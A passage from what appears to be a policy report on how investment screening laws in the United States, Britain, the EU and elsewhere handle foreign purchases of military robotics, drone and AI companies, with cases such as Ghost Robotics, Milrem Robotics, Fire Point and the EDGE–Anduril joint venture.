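The American government let a foreign arms maker buy control of Ghost Robotics, a company whose products are much closer to weapons than TuSimple's trucks were. Ghost Robotics, based in Philadelphia, makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. It can climb stairs and cross rubble, and the US Air Force has used it to patrol a base in Florida. In 2021 another company exhibited a Vision 60 with a rifle on its back. In 2024 the US Army tested one in Saudi Arabia with a rifle on a turret that used artificial intelligence to help aim.

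The robot's walking software does not choose targets, and a human operator was supposed to decide when these rifles fired. But Ghost Robotics knows how to build a robot that can find its way over rough ground while carrying a gun, and stay steady enough to be useful to soldiers. An army with this know-how would still have to add target selection to make a legged autonomous weapon, but it could skip several years of work on everything else.

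LIG Nex1, a South Korean maker of missiles and other military equipment, agreed in December 2023 to buy 60 per cent of Ghost Robotics for $240 million. CFIUS cleared the deal, which closed in July 2024. Outsiders do not know whether CFIUS attached conditions, such as a limit on who may see the control software.

The two deals give a rough idea of how much the buyer's nationality matters. Sun Dream held a fifth of a company that made freight trucks, and the government removed its directors and barred it from buying more shares. LIG Nex1 was allowed to take majority control of a company whose robots had already carried rifles. According to Dechert, tension between the United States and China is still central to how CFIUS assesses risk. South Korea is a treaty ally that hosts American troops, so one would expect officials to treat the two buyers differently.

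But a sale to an ally also spreads know-how. Before July 2024, the team that best understood the Vision 60 robot worked for an American-owned company. Now LIG Nex1, a South Korean arms maker, can direct that team and plan products around its work. American export controls still apply to technical information that leaves the country, even if it goes to the parent company. Within those limits, LIG Nex1 can combine the robots with its own sensors and weapons and offer them to its customers, who include governments in the Middle East. Screening affects which countries get such knowledge first, and in this case it allowed South Korea to get it.

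Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of walking robots, has had two foreign owners. The American military paid for some of its early work, including BigDog, a four-legged robot meant to carry loads for soldiers. Google bought the company in 2013 and later sold it to SoftBank of Japan, and South Korea's Hyundai Motor Group bought an 80 per cent stake in 2021. The engineers stayed in Massachusetts throughout. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Ghost Robotics, an American company with similar skills and also a South Korean owner, did not sign. The two companies therefore have opposite policies on weapons, and no screening authority imposed either policy.

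### Piaggio Aerospace

Piaggio Aerospace, an aircraft and engine company in north-western Italy, has had two foreign owners with an interest in military drones. The first was Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates. Under Mubadala, Piaggio developed the HammerHead, an unmanned surveillance aircraft based on its Avanti business plane, and the Emirati armed forces ordered it. A prototype crashed into the sea off Sicily in 2016, and Mubadala stopped financing the company in 2018. Piaggio then spent more than six years in a form of insolvency administration.

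Mubadala's purchase gave it control of a drone programme, but the project failed to produce a drone that it could put into service, even though Mubadala had the money, an experienced Italian workforce, and a home government that wanted the product. Ownership gives a buyer access to a company's existing know-how, which in this case was not yet enough to finish the drone.

The second owner is Baykar, the Turkish maker of the Bayraktar TB2, an armed drone that Ukraine and Azerbaijan have used in war. Italy's industry ministry chose Baykar's bid in December 2024, and the sale closed in June 2025. The government used its golden power to attach conditions. It had an obvious reason to do so, since Piaggio services engines and aircraft for the Italian armed forces, and Turkey, although a NATO member, is outside the European Union.

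Baykar, a Turkish company, knows far more about military drones than Piaggio does, so most of the drone know-how is likely to flow into Italy. Baykar planned to build its own drones at Piaggio's factory alongside the Avanti, and it set up a joint venture with Leonardo to develop unmanned aircraft. In return, Baykar gets a factory inside the European Union and engineers who know how to get an aircraft certified there. Conditions that stop Italian knowledge from leaving would not limit the spread of Baykar's methods for making armed drones.

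### KUKA

Germany attached no conditions to Midea's 2016 purchase of the robot maker KUKA, despite the alarm the deal caused. Midea offered €115 a share, which valued KUKA at about €4.5 billion, and acquired roughly 95 per cent of the company. The economics ministry looked at the deal that August and declined to open a full review. Under the law at the time, it could intervene only if the purchase endangered public order or security, and KUKA mostly made robot arms for car factories.

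The United States was stricter, although KUKA was a German company. KUKA had an American subsidiary that built assembly lines for aircraft makers, some of which produced military planes. KUKA reportedly sold that business to an American company to obtain clearance from CFIUS, which came at the end of 2016. Because KUKA sold the business before Midea, the Chinese buyer, took over, nobody had to spend years monitoring Midea's access to sensitive files. This kind of condition is much easier to enforce than a technology control plan, but it works only if the sensitive part is a separate business. It would not have worked for TuSimple, which needed its perception software to remain a self-driving truck company.

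In Germany, the only protection was a contract between the two companies. Midea promised to keep KUKA's headquarters and factories, protect its customers' data and leave its intellectual property with KUKA. The promises ran until the end of 2023. Midea bought out the last small shareholders in 2022, and since the contract expired it has been able to run KUKA much like any other subsidiary. A government could have insisted on a longer period, or on the right to enforce the promises itself.

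The KUKA deal led Germany to tighten its investment screening law. In 2017 Germany gave officials more time for reviews and required buyers to report purchases of critical infrastructure companies. In 2018 it lowered the review threshold for the most sensitive sectors from 25 to 10 per cent, and in 2021 it added artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and robots to the list of technologies that buyers must report. The deal also helped bring about the European Union's 2019 investment screening framework.

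The German entry for robots covers only machines for special conditions, such as handling high explosives, withstanding strong radiation or working at least 200 metres under water. A foreign buyer of a company that makes only ordinary factory robots, like most of those KUKA made, might still not have to report the purchase under that entry.

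## Sovereign wealth funds and state-owned buyers

Some foreign buyers belong to governments. Chinese state groups were behind the purchase of Alpi Aviation, and the government of Abu Dhabi owned Piaggio Aerospace through its fund Mubadala. The danger to a company's know-how is much greater when a government buys shares to equip its army than when it buys them to pay for its citizens' pensions.

### Funds that want returns and buyers that want technology

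Norway's oil fund owns small stakes in thousands of listed companies, and its rules bar it from holding more than 10 per cent of the votes in any of them. It invests for dividends and rising share prices, and nobody at the fund could use a drone company's source code if an analyst received it.

Besides making money, other state funds have to bring technology to their own countries. In the United Arab Emirates, the Tawazun Council buys equipment for the armed forces and builds up the country's defence industry, and its Strategic Development Fund invests in foreign companies. Such a fund has a reason to ask a company to open a laboratory in Abu Dhabi or train local engineers. The fund's staff don't need to understand the technology if they can introduce the company to someone who does.

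A state arms company can use the know-how directly. The UAE created EDGE Group in 2019, and the group now has more than 35 companies in fields such as missiles, space and cyber technology. Its revenue of $4.9 billion in 2024 ranked it 37th among the world's arms companies, according to dev.ua's *Acquisition of a stake in Fire Point by investors from the UAE* (2026). If EDGE buys a drone maker, EDGE's engineers can read the drone maker's test reports and try its fixes on their own aircraft.

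These differences are hard to apply in law. Mubadala holds many ordinary financial investments, but it also used Piaggio to develop a military drone. EDGE belongs to an Emirati sovereign wealth fund, according to dev.ua. A government that owns both a fund and an arms company can tell one to help the other, and it can change the fund's instructions after the fund has invested.

Most screening laws look at ownership because officials can usually establish it from documents, while a fund's intentions are much harder to prove. There is also an economic reason to be suspicious of state money in general. A private investor who overpays for a company loses money, but a government may accept that loss because it wants the technology.

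Ownership is still a poor guide to how much knowledge a deal will transfer. LIG Nex1, the South Korean company that bought Ghost Robotics, is not a state company, but its engineers can probably learn as much from a walking robot as EDGE's could. Mars, which bought Alpi, looked like a small private company until Italian police traced its owners. A rule based on state ownership can burden a state pension fund that has no use for the technology, while missing a private arms maker or a state buyer using a shell company.

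### How American law counts a government's stake

Congress wrote a special rule for government buyers in 1992, after the French state-owned arms company Thomson-CSF tried to buy the missile business of LTV, a bankrupt American group. The current version, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, defines a foreign government-controlled transaction as one that could give control of an American business to a foreign government, or to an entity that a foreign government controls or that acts on its behalf.

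When a state-owned foreign buyer would take control of a US company, CFIUS must open a full investigation after its first review, even if the review found nothing worrying. It can skip the investigation only if the Treasury Secretary and the head of the lead agency (the department in charge of the case) jointly determine that the deal will not impair national security. They can delegate this decision only to their deputies. The rule does not apply to a state fund that buys a tenth of a company and gets a board seat without control.

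In 2018 Congress added a duty to file when an investor acquires a "substantial interest" in a TID US business (technology, infrastructure or data) and a foreign government has a substantial interest in the investor. Under eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, the investor must acquire at least 25 per cent of the votes in the US business, and the national and regional governments of a single foreign state must hold at least 49 per cent of the votes in the investor.

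Many state investors own companies through other companies. The regulations treat a parent company's stake in its subsidiary as 100 per cent. In other cases, officials multiply the percentages along the chain of ownership. If an investment fund has a general partner (the firm that manages it), only the state's stake in the general partner counts. The table applies these rules to five investors in a TID US business. The third and fourth come from the official examples.

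| Investor | State's share, as counted | Stake it buys | Must it file under this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms company that a state owns outright | 100% | 30% | Yes |
| The same arms company | 100% | 12% | No |
| Company with a 51% owner that is 75% state-owned | 75% | 30% | Yes |
| Company with a 49% shareholder that is 75% state-owned | 36.75% | 30% | No |
| Fund with 80% of its money from a state, but an independent manager | 0% | 30% | No |

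The last row makes sense if the manager is independent and the state is a passive investor. But a government that supplies most of a fund's money can influence the manager without owning any of the management firm, because the manager will want the government to invest in the next fund too.

According to the eCFR, the duty does not apply to investors from "excepted" foreign states, a short list of close allies that includes Britain and Australia. Funds that a non-foreign general partner manages exclusively are also exempt, as long as foreign investors on the fund's advisory bodies cannot control its decisions.

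The statute allows CFIUS to set the threshold for a substantial interest as low as 10 per cent, but the committee set it at 25. State funds that invest in young technology companies often buy stakes between those two figures. These funds may still have to file under the separate export licence test.

The rule also covers only TID businesses, so EDGE would have no duty on technology grounds to report buying an entire American company whose drone software was on none of the relevant export control lists. CFIUS would normally have to investigate such a deal if it heard about it.

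One provision is meant to distinguish state investors by how they behave. CFIUS may waive the duty to file if an investor shows that it has a history of cooperating with the committee and that no foreign government directs its investments. The waiver would suit a fund run like Norway's.

### The Known Investor Program

Since 2025, the United States has judged state investors mainly by how independent they are from China. In the America First Investment Policy of February 2025, the White House welcomed money from allies and partners, "some of whom have tremendous sovereign wealth funds". It promised to ease restrictions on sensitive American assets in proportion to an investor's "verifiable distance and independence" from the technology-acquisition practices of China and other adversaries. It also promised a fast track for investors from some allied and partner countries.

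The policy still allows passive investment from every country. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, passive means that the investor has no control, no voting or board rights, no managerial influence and no access to non-public technology or technical information. This definition suits the control of know-how better than an ownership percentage does, because it covers access to technical information.

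The Treasury is building the fast track under the name Known Investor Program. Frequent investors would give CFIUS detailed information about their owners, managers and business ties in advance, so that officials would not have to start from nothing with each new deal. The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) proposed these eligibility tests, among others:

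- The investor has filed at least three deals with CFIUS in the past three years and expects to file another within twelve months.
- CFIUS has not found in the past five years that it made a material misstatement or broke a material mitigation condition.
- Its headquarters is not in an adversary country, and no adversary government owns more than 10 per cent of it or can appoint one of its directors.
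- It does not use equipment from companies on certain American blacklists, or build such equipment into its own products.

The equipment test could be a problem for Gulf investors because Gulf telephone networks have used a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms maker on one of the blacklists. But the tests apply to the entities that join the program and in some cases their parents, not automatically to every company in a fund's portfolio. A state fund could apparently pass even if it also owns an arms maker or telecoms company with close ties to China. Officials could still ask about those ties in the questionnaire or when they review a particular deal.

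Membership would not guarantee approval, and it may not save much time. About 70 per cent of the deals that CFIUS reviewed over the past five years already cleared in the first phase, according to the Treasury Department. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, points out that officials would still have to examine the American company in every case, because even a trusted buyer may want something sensitive. Investors with a good record might find that the extra paperwork outweighs the benefits.

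The program was still in its pilot phase in September 2026, and Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge, expected it to go live early in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). According to CFIUS, the pilot uses a sample of the most frequent filers from different countries. Their names are confidential, so outsiders do not know whether a Gulf fund is among them. A Gulf fund's inclusion would not be surprising, since the UAE was among the five countries with the most filings in 2024, according to CSIS.

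Advance vetting works best for facts that change slowly, such as who owns the investor. It works less well for onward transfer, because a fund that passes in January can sign a research partnership with a Chinese company in June. CSIS expects investors would have to update their information periodically. The frequency of those updates will matter a good deal if the investor is a state with many business partners.

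### State ownership in British law

Britain has no special filing rule for state-owned investors. The NSI Act applies the same thresholds to a pension fund, a foreign arms company and a British one. In its published statement on how it uses the Act, the government writes that it does not regard sovereign wealth funds or state-owned companies as inherently more likely to threaten national security. Officials assess the risk from each buyer individually, including its ties to a government. Two Emirati investments show how this works for minority stakes.

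Reaction Engines, a company in Oxfordshire, was developing engines for very fast aircraft. Its best-known invention was a heat exchanger that could cool an engine's incoming air in a fraction of a second. This could be useful for high-speed missiles, though it is not autonomy technology. Tawazun's Strategic Development Fund wanted 12.1 per cent of the company and one board seat with voting rights, according to the minister's letter to Parliament (Callanan, 2022, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*).

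The minister allowed the purchase on conditions in September 2022. The UK government's *Acquisition of shares in Reaction Engines Limited by Tawazun Strategic Development Fund* (2022) attributes the conditions to the risk that "hostile actors" might covertly access sensitive intellectual property and gain military capability from it. The notice does not identify those actors. Its wording suggests that ministers worried at least as much about who might get the technology through Tawazun, or by spying on it, as about what the UAE itself would do with it. Ministers did not publish the conditions.

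Paragraf, near Cambridge, makes electronic sensors from graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In June 2025 ministers let a subsidiary of Mubadala buy 12.8 per cent of the company in two steps, first 7.82 per cent and then 4.98 per cent. The UK government's *Acquisition of fully diluted 12.8% of shareholding in Paragraf Limited* (2025) refers to conditions on information security, operations and governance, and gives the security of Paragraf's intellectual property as the reason for them.

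Both stakes were about half the size that requires notification in Britain, so either the parties notified voluntarily or officials called the deals in. In both notices, ministers relied on the part of the Act that covers "material influence". The two cases are therefore good evidence of what ministers can do about a small stake in a technology company. An investor with 12 per cent of a drone software firm and a board seat would be in nearly the same position as Tawazun, though a private fund with a government as its main backer might attract less attention.

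### State ownership in European Union law

The EU does more than Britain to single out state investors, but it still leaves decisions to national governments. Since 2019, EU rules have encouraged officials to consider whether a foreign government controls the investor, including through large amounts of funding. Under the new regulation, governments also automatically share information about such investors' deals in the mandatory sectors. This may help because other governments may know things about the buyer that the host country does not.

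A separate EU law on foreign subsidies, in force since 2023, lets the Commission itself block or set conditions on acquisitions that foreign governments have subsidised. Its purpose is fair competition rather than security. Companies generally have to notify a deal only if the target has at least €500 million in EU turnover, about a hundred times the sales of a company like Alpi, so the law would rarely apply to firms that develop drone autonomy.

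### Milrem Robotics and the defence-fund rules

EU law affected a robot maker in Estonia more directly, through the conditions on its research grants. Milrem Robotics makes the THeMIS, a low tracked vehicle that can carry supplies, a stretcher or a gun. EDGE announced on 15 February 2023 that it had acquired a majority stake in the company. Estonia's parliament had adopted a screening law in January, but it did not take effect until September. The purchase, billed as the largest foreign investment in Estonia's defence industry, therefore needed no clearance under that law.

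Defense News reported a month later that Milrem pointed to another authority, the Strategic Goods Commission, which helps decide on exports to countries such as the UAE. The commission could refuse to let Milrem send a controlled design to Abu Dhabi, but it did not judge who should own the company.

Milrem also led iMUGS, an EU project to design a common architecture for unmanned military ground vehicles. The European Commission awarded the project nearly $40 million in 2020. Thirteen organisations from seven countries took part, using the THeMIS as their reference vehicle. EDGE was therefore buying a company that worked daily with the know-how of other European arms makers.

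The programme's rules barred companies controlled by a non-EU country unless their own government guaranteed to the Commission that the foreign owner would not undermine the EU's security interests and that project information would stay inside the EU. Milrem said that it had "clear legal boundaries" against sharing sensitive EU and NATO intellectual property with EDGE, and that it had negotiated the sale with those programmes' requirements in mind.

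The Commission began its assessment in March 2023 and accepted Estonia's guarantees in July, as Gosselin-Malo reported for C4ISRNET. Milrem could keep leading iMUGS and take part in other projects under the European Defence Fund, which succeeded the programme that funded iMUGS. This was the first time a non-EU owner had gained control of a company while it was leading a major European robotics project.

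The grant rules gave the Commission leverage because Milrem wanted to keep its place in these projects. In some ways, the rules are better designed than a screening law to control know-how. They govern what information may reach the owner, and they apply for as long as the company wants the money, whereas a screening authority usually decides only once. They also apply to a company that has already been sold.

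The Commission could have taken the project away from Milrem, but it could not have stopped the sale. The guarantees covered only EU-funded work, and Milrem had been developing the THeMIS for years before iMUGS began. That older knowledge was subject only to export controls and to whatever Milrem and its new owner had agreed. A European company that has never asked for a defence grant has no funding to lose under these rules. A screening authority could have set conditions for the whole company, though there is no sign that Estonia wanted to block the deal.

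In January 2024 the UAE's defence ministry ordered 60 ground robots from Milrem, a very large order for such machines. Its soldiers will test the robots, and Milrem's engineers will learn from the results. The UAE could have bought the robots without owning the company, but ownership means that Milrem's parent can also use those lessons in its other products.

In 2023 EDGE also bought half of SIATT, a Brazilian missile company, and 52 per cent of ANAVIA, a Swiss maker of unmanned helicopters. Brazil has no significant security screening, and Switzerland had no general screening law at the time. The Swiss parliament has since passed one that applies only to buyers under foreign state control. All three 2023 purchases were in countries with no general screening law in force. EDGE may have chosen those countries for that reason, or it may just have found companies there that it wanted and could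 afford.

### Fire Point

EDGE's most ambitious bid is for Fire Point, a Ukrainian weapons company that had 18 employees when it started in 2022 and now has about 3,500. Its main product is the FP-1, an attack drone for strikes deep inside Russia, and it also makes the long-range Flamingo cruise missile. EDGE wanted to buy 30 per cent for roughly $760 million, which would value the company at about $2.5 billion.

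Fire Point has know-how that EDGE could not easily develop at home. Its engineers see which drones get through Russian jamming and air defences, and can change the next batch. It has also learned to build the drones in large numbers under bombardment. A large shareholder with a right to regular technical reports could keep learning from the war. The terms offered to EDGE are not public, so it is unclear whether a 30 per cent stake would include a right to such reports.

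EDGE applied to Ukraine's Antimonopoly Committee on 30 December 2025. According to razomua.media (2026), the committee returned the application without considering it on 14 January 2026 because it did not meet procedural requirements, though some commentators suspected other reasons. The decision was not a security veto, because the committee is a competition authority and had not examined the deal.

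Accounts of what happened next conflict. Kyiv Post's *AMCU Returned the UAE EDGE’s Application to Purchase Stake* reported that a second attempt was under way. Fire Point's chief executive, Iryna Terekh, said in March that the company had added the missing documents and resubmitted the application. The committee denied this, and as of May it had received no new application in 2026. Razomua.media describes the talks as stalled, although Denys Shtilerman, Fire Point's chief designer, says the matter is not closed.

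If the deal is revived, the Ukrainian government will have other ways to influence it, because the government is Fire Point's main wartime customer and controls arms exports. But it also has a strong interest in $760 million of new money for weapons production. Because it needs drones now, it may reasonably worry less about who will understand the technology in five years.

### Gulf stakes in AI developers

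The largest Gulf investments in technology now go to companies that develop general-purpose AI. MGX, an investment company that Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 set up in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. In early 2026 Humain, a Saudi state-owned company tasked with building a domestic AI industry, announced a $3 billion investment in xAI.

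These stakes seem to carry little formal power. At OpenAI, the controlling non-profit foundation has appointed all the directors since a restructuring in October 2025, so MGX has no right to choose one. In 2024, a Mubadala company bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a leaked July 2025 memo that the company wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf.

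Less is known about the funds' information rights, because companies usually keep shareholder agreements private until they list on a stock exchange. American venture contracts commonly entitle larger investors to regular accounts and visits, but let the company withhold trade secrets. A fund on those terms would learn how fast OpenAI or Anthropic was spending money, but would not receive the trained models or the methods for making them. If it also had no board or observer seat and no say in decisions about the technology, its stake would not be a covered investment, whatever its size.

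Amodei worried in his memo that the implicit promise of more money in later rounds could give investors "soft power", which these rules do not measure. A company that expects to need another ten billion dollars next year may take seriously a shareholder's request to build a data centre in the Gulf. OpenAI has joined a project with G42 to build one in Abu Dhabi, and xAI and Humain plan one in Saudi Arabia. The companies agreed to those projects in separate contracts, which could transfer more technology than the shareholdings do.

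Bloomberg News reported in 2023 that CFIUS had made Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, sell its small stake in Rain AI, an American start-up that designed AI chips. Chip designs are compact and valuable, and an investor close to such a small company could learn a lot about its designs.

Government stakes in the big AI developers probably matter less for autonomous weapons than their size suggests. These companies mostly know how to train and run very large models. An army might use such a model to plan missions or write software for its drones, but it can often buy access as an ordinary customer. A 12 per cent stake in a drone navigation company, with a seat on the board, may bring a government closer to the know-how it needs for much less money.

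### Where the know-how might go next

American and British officials mostly regard the UAE as a partner, but they worry that technology could pass through it to China, Russia or a side it backs in a regional war. The UAE has bought armed drones from China as well as weapons from the United States and Europe, so its armed forces work with engineers from rival countries. In May 2025 Amnesty International concluded that Chinese-made guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan had almost certainly come through the UAE. The Emirati government denies arming either side there.

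That report concerned finished weapons, which leave fragments and serial numbers for investigators to find, whereas know-how leaves much less evidence. There is no public proof that EDGE, Tawazun or Mubadala passed anything they learned from Milrem, Reaction Engines or Paragraf to a third country. For Milrem, the lack of proof is some evidence that no transfer took place, because several governments have had reason to watch the company since 2023. A transfer could still have happened, since officials in Tallinn or London could hardly detect a conversation between engineers in Abu Dhabi.

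Gulf investors have also given up Chinese ties when they stood to gain enough in return. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The UAE wanted American chips and models, which gave Washington continuing leverage. Estonia and small British companies have nothing comparable to offer, so they have to rely more on the written conditions.

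Supporters of these investments reply that young defence companies need money, and that a firm without it will lose its know-how anyway. Milrem's experience supports their case, since the company kept its base in Estonia and its leading role in iMUGS while gaining a wealthy owner and a large customer.

State investors may be more patient than venture funds, but they can also decide that a project has failed. Mubadala stopped funding Piaggio in 2018. Tawazun's fund led a £40 million investment round in Reaction Engines, after ministers allowed it to take part, but the company ran out of money and failed to raise more. It went into administration on 31 October 2024, and most of its roughly 200 staff lost their jobs.

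The collapse also exposed a gap in the protection, because conditions that keep a shareholder away from a company's files do not keep the engineers together when the company fails. Some of the know-how stayed in Britain, though no screening decision arranged this. In 2025 the engineering firm Frazer-Nash began to lead a European Space Agency project that uses Reaction Engines' cooling technology and includes some of its former engineers.

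Accepting state money with conditions is easiest to justify when the buyer is a fund. Tawazun or Mubadala can follow an investment through accounts and general progress reports, so the fund loses little if it is barred from seeing designs. Officials can then check a short list of people and documents. Ministers can also forbid the company to share technology with third countries without consent, as governments often do when they export arms.

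The same conditions work badly for an arms company such as EDGE. EDGE says it bought Milrem to strengthen its own technology, which it can't do if the two groups of engineers never exchange anything. Officials would have to decide which exchanges to allow and keep monitoring them as the products changed. If they can't do that for years, they should settle the question before the sale. Estonia had no screening law in force that would have let it do so.

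## Transfers that need no takeover

EDGE bought control of Milrem, but it can also learn from a company's engineers without owning the company. In November 2025 it announced a joint venture with Anduril, the American maker of the Altius drone, to develop and build autonomous aircraft in Abu Dhabi. A venture like this involves no foreign purchase of an American business, so CFIUS has nothing to review.

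### Joint ventures abroad

The venture's first product is Omen, a three-metre drone that takes off standing on its tail and then flies like an aeroplane. It builds on work in autonomy and vertical take-off in which Anduril had already invested $850 million, according to TradeArabia. EDGE is adding nearly $200 million, and the partners want to reach full-rate production by the end of 2028. The UAE has ordered the first 50 aircraft.

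EDGE's chairman, Faisal Al Bannai, said that "embedding that capability in the UAE" would speed up the group's own development, Defense and Munitions reported. Integration and testing know-how normally transfers only when a team moves. But engineers from EDGE and Anduril would spend about three years getting the same aircraft to work, so EDGE could learn much of that know-how without hiring anyone from Anduril.

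Italy used its golden power to veto Manta Aircraft's joint venture in China, but American screening law provides no similar power. An early version of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS review American companies that contributed intellectual property and technical support to foreign joint ventures. Large technology companies objected, and Congress left the regulation of such ventures to export controls.

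For military technology, the State Department must approve an agreement on what the American partner may share. It can, for example, allow airframe drawings to go abroad but keep the autonomy source code at home. The Omen venture still needed final approval from both governments when the companies announced it, according to Defence Industry Europe's *EDGE and Anduril to launch joint venture in UAE*. Such an agreement controls the sharing of files better than it controls conversations between engineers.

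EDGE is looking for similar partners in Europe. In February 2026 it agreed with Spain's EM&E Group to explore a joint venture in the UAE for remotely operated weapons. *EDGE and EM&E Explore the Establishment of a Joint Defense Venture* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists technology transfer among the aims.

### Licences and the Anzu case

Companies can also share designs or code through licences, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, is now dealing with a suspected case. The FCC has authority over drones because they contain radios, and it keeps a list of equipment that national security agencies or Congress consider an unacceptable risk.

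In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones to the list. It also added equipment covered by section 1709 of a 2024 defence act, which names the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel. As Mondaq explains, section 1709 also covers equipment from companies that have a joint venture, technology-sharing or licensing agreement with either company.

On 10 August 2026 the FCC proposed to stop Anzu Robotics, a Texas company founded in 2023, from importing and selling its Raptor drones and their controllers. In 2024 two leaders of a House committee had cited security researchers who said the Raptor T was essentially a DJI Mavic 3 painted green (Caixin's *美国拟禁售一本土无人机公司产品 称其与大疆存在关联* (2026)). Anzu says it has American investors and keeps its servers, repairs and customer support in the United States (China Economic Review's *US mulls ban on domestic drone maker over China ties* (2026)).

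The licensing link remains an allegation. The FCC's *Seek Comment on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026) draws a tentative conclusion from public sources, including the House letter and a news article. Anzu answered the FCC's questions in July, but its answer is confidential. The FCC also argues that, regardless of the licence, Anzu's drones count as foreign-made because they come from Malaysia. The ban would not apply to drones that customers already own or to imports for the federal government. In July the FCC had proposed similar limits for equipment from nine other companies.

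If the allegation is true, the technology moved from China to an American brand, whereas screening officials usually worry about transfers in the other direction. Anzu may not have learned much, since another firm apparently builds the drones. The FCC's stated concerns are surveillance, stolen data and unreliable supply. But the case shows how a product's nominal country of origin can change while its design stays the same, with no change of ownership for a screening authority to review.

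An American company could license its navigation code to a foreign drone maker in the same way. CFIUS generally could not review a simple licence, and the FCC's rules would not apply because they cover equipment sold in the United States. That leaves export controls, which would apply only if the code was on a control list. British ministers have a broader power, which they used to block the University of Manchester's licence for its vision chips.

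### Small stakes and the Pentagon study

American officials began to take minority investments seriously because of a Pentagon study. Defense Secretary Ash Carter had asked Michael Brown, a former head of the cybersecurity company Symantec, to lead it. According to MacroPolo (2018), the study circulated inside the government from early 2017 and became public in March 2018.

Brown and Singh (2018), in *China's Technology Transfer Strategy*, found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 per cent of all American venture deals between 2015 and 2017. The investors' main fields included artificial intelligence, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Most of these deals were outside CFIUS's jurisdiction at the time. They also listed joint ventures and purchases of assets from bankrupt companies as gaps in its jurisdiction.

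Brown and Singh's percentage measures participation, so a Chinese fund that supplied 2 percent of the money in a round counts the same as one that supplied all of it. It also doesn't measure what the investors learned. Brown and Singh acknowledged that they had too few examples to show a standard method of combining investment with other kinds of transfer.

For example, the Chinese company Alibaba had a great deal of influence over Quixey, a search start-up in Silicon Valley, without needing to control it. Alibaba was both a large investor in Quixey and one of its most important customers. It refused to pay for custom technology it had ordered, then used Quixey's shortage of cash to negotiate favourable financing terms.

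Neurala, a Boston start-up, was closer to military autonomy. It demonstrated its software to Deborah Lee James, then secretary of the Air Force, by programming a small ground drone from an electronics shop to recognise and follow her. Its chief executive, Max Versace, told Defense News (2017) that she had said the Air Force should put the technology everywhere, but that "no one followed up". Neurala later sold a minority stake to Haiyin Capital, a Chinese fund backed by the state-run Everbright Group.

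Versace said the company had taken major precautions to keep its source code from the investors. No public evidence contradicts this, but no outside authority checked it at the time. Fortune's *U.S. May Restrict Chinese Investment in Silicon Valley AI* (2017) reported that a draft of the Pentagon study warned that a start-up with Chinese money might become off-limits for defence work. The United States could then lose the use of the know-how even if China never got it.

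The study helped persuade Congress to pass FIRRMA, according to Presidential Innovation Fellows, a federal technology programme. If Neurala sold the same stake today, CFIUS could review the sale only if the investor got certain rights and the software was on a relevant export control list. Emily Kilcrease, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security think tank, pointed to this gap in testimony to a congressional commission. In *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Kilcrease (2023) calculated that Chinese venture investors had joined funding rounds worth over $2 billion for American AI companies since FIRRMA. She could not tell from the data how sensitive the companies' technology was.

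### Money behind funds

A foreign investor can also invest in an American venture fund, which then buys shares in a start-up in its own name. The start-up may know only the fund's manager. ODNI's *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors*, a bulletin from the American intelligence community, warns that some investors use limited partnerships and intermediaries in third countries to hide where their money comes from.

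CFIUS can review some holdings of limited partners who are not passive, so the law firm Buchalter (2026) tells new fund managers that it now matters who their limited partners are. But officials would have to see the side agreements to find the partners who are not passive.

American grant rules require more disclosure. Start-ups that apply for federal small-business research money must disclose any foreign stake of 5 per cent or more and any investment from an American fund with foreign limited partners, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). The government introduced these checks after a long period without formal vetting. Bloomberg Government's *Senator Flags China Ties in Program to Aid Defense Startups* (2025) reported that a Senate investigation later concluded that six of the top 25 recipients of these awards had "troubling ties" to China. One recipient's leader had served on the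 board of a Chinese state-backed investment vehicle. Such ties do not prove that anyone transferred technology. The disclosure rules also do not cover start-ups that never apply for a grant.

The ODNI bulletin describes an even simpler method, in which a supposed investor asks for technical files as part of due diligence (the checks buyers make before investing) and then doesn't invest. Because no deal takes place, there is no investment to screen. The company's best protection is to keep its source code out of the data room until it knows who the investor is.

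### New laboratories and hired engineers

Foreign companies can open their own laboratories near the people they want to hire. Baidu, the Chinese search company, set up its Institute for Deep Learning in Silicon Valley in 2013 to compete with Google, Apple and Facebook for AI researchers. CFIUS could not review this because Baidu was not buying an existing American business. CFIUS can now review some land purchases near military bases, but that power depends on the location rather than the work done there.

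The White House said in February 2025 that it wanted stronger CFIUS authority over new foreign-owned facilities in the United States, to limit adversaries' access to American talent in sensitive technologies. Congress would have to grant that authority. Officials could then block a foreign company from opening a laboratory, but the company could still offer the same engineers jobs in another country.

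Hiring is usually legal, as when Baidu recruited Qi Lu, the architect of Microsoft's AI strategy, as its chief operating officer. An employee who takes trade secrets along commits a crime. Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, told the company in 2018 that he was leaving to work for the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. The FBI arrested him at San Jose airport before he could fly to China, and he pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors could use the files he had copied as evidence, but they could not have charged him for remembering how the project's engineers solved a problem.

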